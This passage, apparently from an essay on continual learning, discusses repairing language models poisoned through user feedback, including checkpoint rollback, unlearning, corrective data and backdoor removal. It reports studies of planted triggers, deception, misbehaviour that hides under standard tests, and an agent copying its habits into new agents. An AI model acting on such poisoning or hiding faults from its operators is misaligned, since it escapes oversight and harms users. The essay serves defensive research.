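A trial would be more informative if combined with access limits. If the trial version could not upload to unfamiliar addresses and the operator logged every blocked attempt, the log would show the hook's first attempt to send the keys. The operator might then notice nearly every case of this kind without any keys leaking. The operator would still need other measures for harm that users welcome, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

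### Going back to an old checkpoint

If the operator saved a checkpoint before the poisoning began, restoring it removes the lesson from the weights completely, even if nobody knows what the lesson was. As with a skill library, restoring an earlier version also removes everything useful learned since. The operator has to remove the hostile feedback from its records before resuming training, or the model may learn the same lesson again. The operator also needs to check any memories and skills the poisoned model wrote.

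An operator can recover the good lessons by restoring the checkpoint and repeating the later training without the bad examples. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that this can be done exactly. The method records the order of the examples, the random choices and the learning rates during the original training. When it repeats the training, it replaces the unwanted examples with blanks. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every weight matched those from a separate reference run without the unwanted examples.

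The operator must start keeping these records before anything goes wrong, but they are small, taking up less than 0.04% as much space as one checkpoint. The larger cost is the training. If m bad examples are scattered at random through a training run, the share that the operator must repeat is, on average, about

m / (m + 1).

That means repeating half the run for one example, 95% for 20 and over 99% for the 200 votes used in *LLM Hypnosis*. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples, repeating the training took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run. Much less training has to be repeated if all the hostile feedback arrived recently.

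Online learning adds a difficulty that this experiment didn't have. After the poisoning, users rate answers from the poisoned model, so their honest feedback may not apply to the repaired model, which would have answered differently.

### Removing one lesson from the weights

Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by editing the current model, a process called "unlearning". *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model. No method reliably removed every kind of poison, even when given all the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. In simpler models, the team found that poison changed the weights more than an equal amount of ordinary data did, and in directions that further training on clean data did little to reverse.

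An old checkpoint can help here as well. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, train the old checkpoint on only the bad documents, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change from the current model:

repaired model = current model − α × (old checkpoint trained on the bad documents − old checkpoint).

The number α sets how much to subtract. The current model keeps most of what it has learned since the checkpoint. In one test, misinformation had cut an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about well-known people and things to 44.3%. The repair raised it to 64.0%, close to the 64.8% of a model that never saw the misinformation. The best rival method reached 49.2%. The repair worked well against false facts, but the experiment did not include hidden triggers or actions with tools.

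These methods need a list of the bad examples, and an operator may find only some of them. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the poison. Even full retraining would then leave in place the poison the operator missed.

Correcting harmful training examples may work better than deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained a model on ordinary chats and 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 28.5% of test questions, most of which had nothing to do with medicine. Deleting half of the bad advice before training lowered this rate only to 26.3%, presumably because the more than 3,000 remaining bad examples were still enough to cause misalignment. Replacing the same half with good advice lowered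 it to 14.1%.

Good advice also helped repair a model that had already learned from bad advice. The good advice worked about as well when it answered different medical questions from the bad advice, so an operator who knew the subject of an attack might not need to find every hostile conversation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that a small number of correct examples suppressed this kind of broad misbehaviour, but warned that other kinds might be harder to remove.

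Some repairs hide a harmful lesson instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good conduct. The model passed the standard tests, but it misbehaved about ten times as often when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code, though still in only 0.41% of answers.

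The effect was much stronger when the good and bad examples were mixed, as they would be in a service that learns from its users. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of ordinary answers but in 22.3% of answers formatted as code. After repairing a model, an operator should therefore test it on prompts that resemble the original poisoned examples.

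Later training may also undo a repair, which is a serious weakness in a model that keeps training every day. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, cut deception in two large models from over 50% of test cases to under 3%, but about ten training steps on deceptive examples brought most of it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

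If a harmful behaviour has a hidden trigger, the operator may not know what to remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to edit a hidden behaviour out of the model's weights, but the operator must already have identified the trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a method that doesn't require this. They took an agent with a hidden harmful behaviour, planted a second one with a trigger they knew, and then trained the agent to ignore that trigger. Planting the second behaviour alone erased the original in about 56% of experiments. After both steps, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Sometimes the attacker's trigger survived the first step but set off the newly planted action instead. Traces of the original trigger remained inside the repaired model.

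*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise found that training away one hidden behaviour can remove others. These are the most encouraging results for an operator who doesn't know the trigger, but the researchers planted every behaviour themselves, and none was learned from users' votes. Restoring a clean checkpoint, if the operator has one, is still much more dependable.

### Should public systems learn in their weights at all?

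Because lessons are so hard to remove from a model's weights, some researchers would rather not store them there. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours updates that are "bounded" and "legible". Bounded updates can't move a system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and legible updates store lessons as text that people can read.

The best argument for storing lessons in notes is that it makes mistakes easier to find and undo. A filter can check both the notes and the conversations they came from, which helps against an attacker who spreads a harmful lesson over many conversations that look innocent on their own. If the system still goes wrong, the operator can delete the notes and get the tested model back.

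The weights could still improve under this plan. A developer could let a model learn freely inside the company and release a copy with frozen weights to the public as often as it could test one thoroughly. The authors think learning through text will plausibly be good enough to automate most office work, but they are less sure about the hardest research.

Steven Byrnes gives the strongest argument about the limits of text notes. He imagines an AI that invents a new field, then other fields that build on it, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. If its weights never changed, it would have to work from notes containing centuries of ideas that it had never absorbed in training. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn this way at all, but argues that if they can, their weights will have to change. The point also applies to more ordinary work. A programmer who has spent years on a project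 knows things about it that would be hard to write down, and a model that only rereads its notes may never become as good.

This is a good reason to update weights, but a weaker reason to update them live, because a public assistant seldom has to invent a new field within a day. Its developer could collect a week's lessons, train on them, and test the result before releasing it.

The case for live learning is stronger after something has gone wrong. If a model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its operator could retrain it within hours instead of leaving the fault in place until the next release. Retraining might also be more reliable than adding a line to the system prompt, since the model could learn to handle similar situations too. But Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a rushed correction could hide the fault. Changing the system prompt can also sometimes limit the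 problem until a proper repair is ready, as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's prompt did.

Competition may lead companies to release models that learn freely in their weights before there is enough evidence to judge whether that is safe. If anyone can download such a model, and it becomes much more useful than the cautious alternatives, companies will be under pressure to offer one too. That pressure would explain a decision to release these models, but it wouldn't make them safer.

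Storing lessons as text is also risky. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that an agent's own notes can weaken its refusals, and a memory misled Microsoft's agent. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent that wanted to spread its habits could start another agent with the same files. If the habits were stored in weights, it would have to steal the weights.

The dispute is partly about how much users would lose if a model learned through text and received tested weight updates every week or two, instead of live weight updates. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same work with hostile users among the customers.
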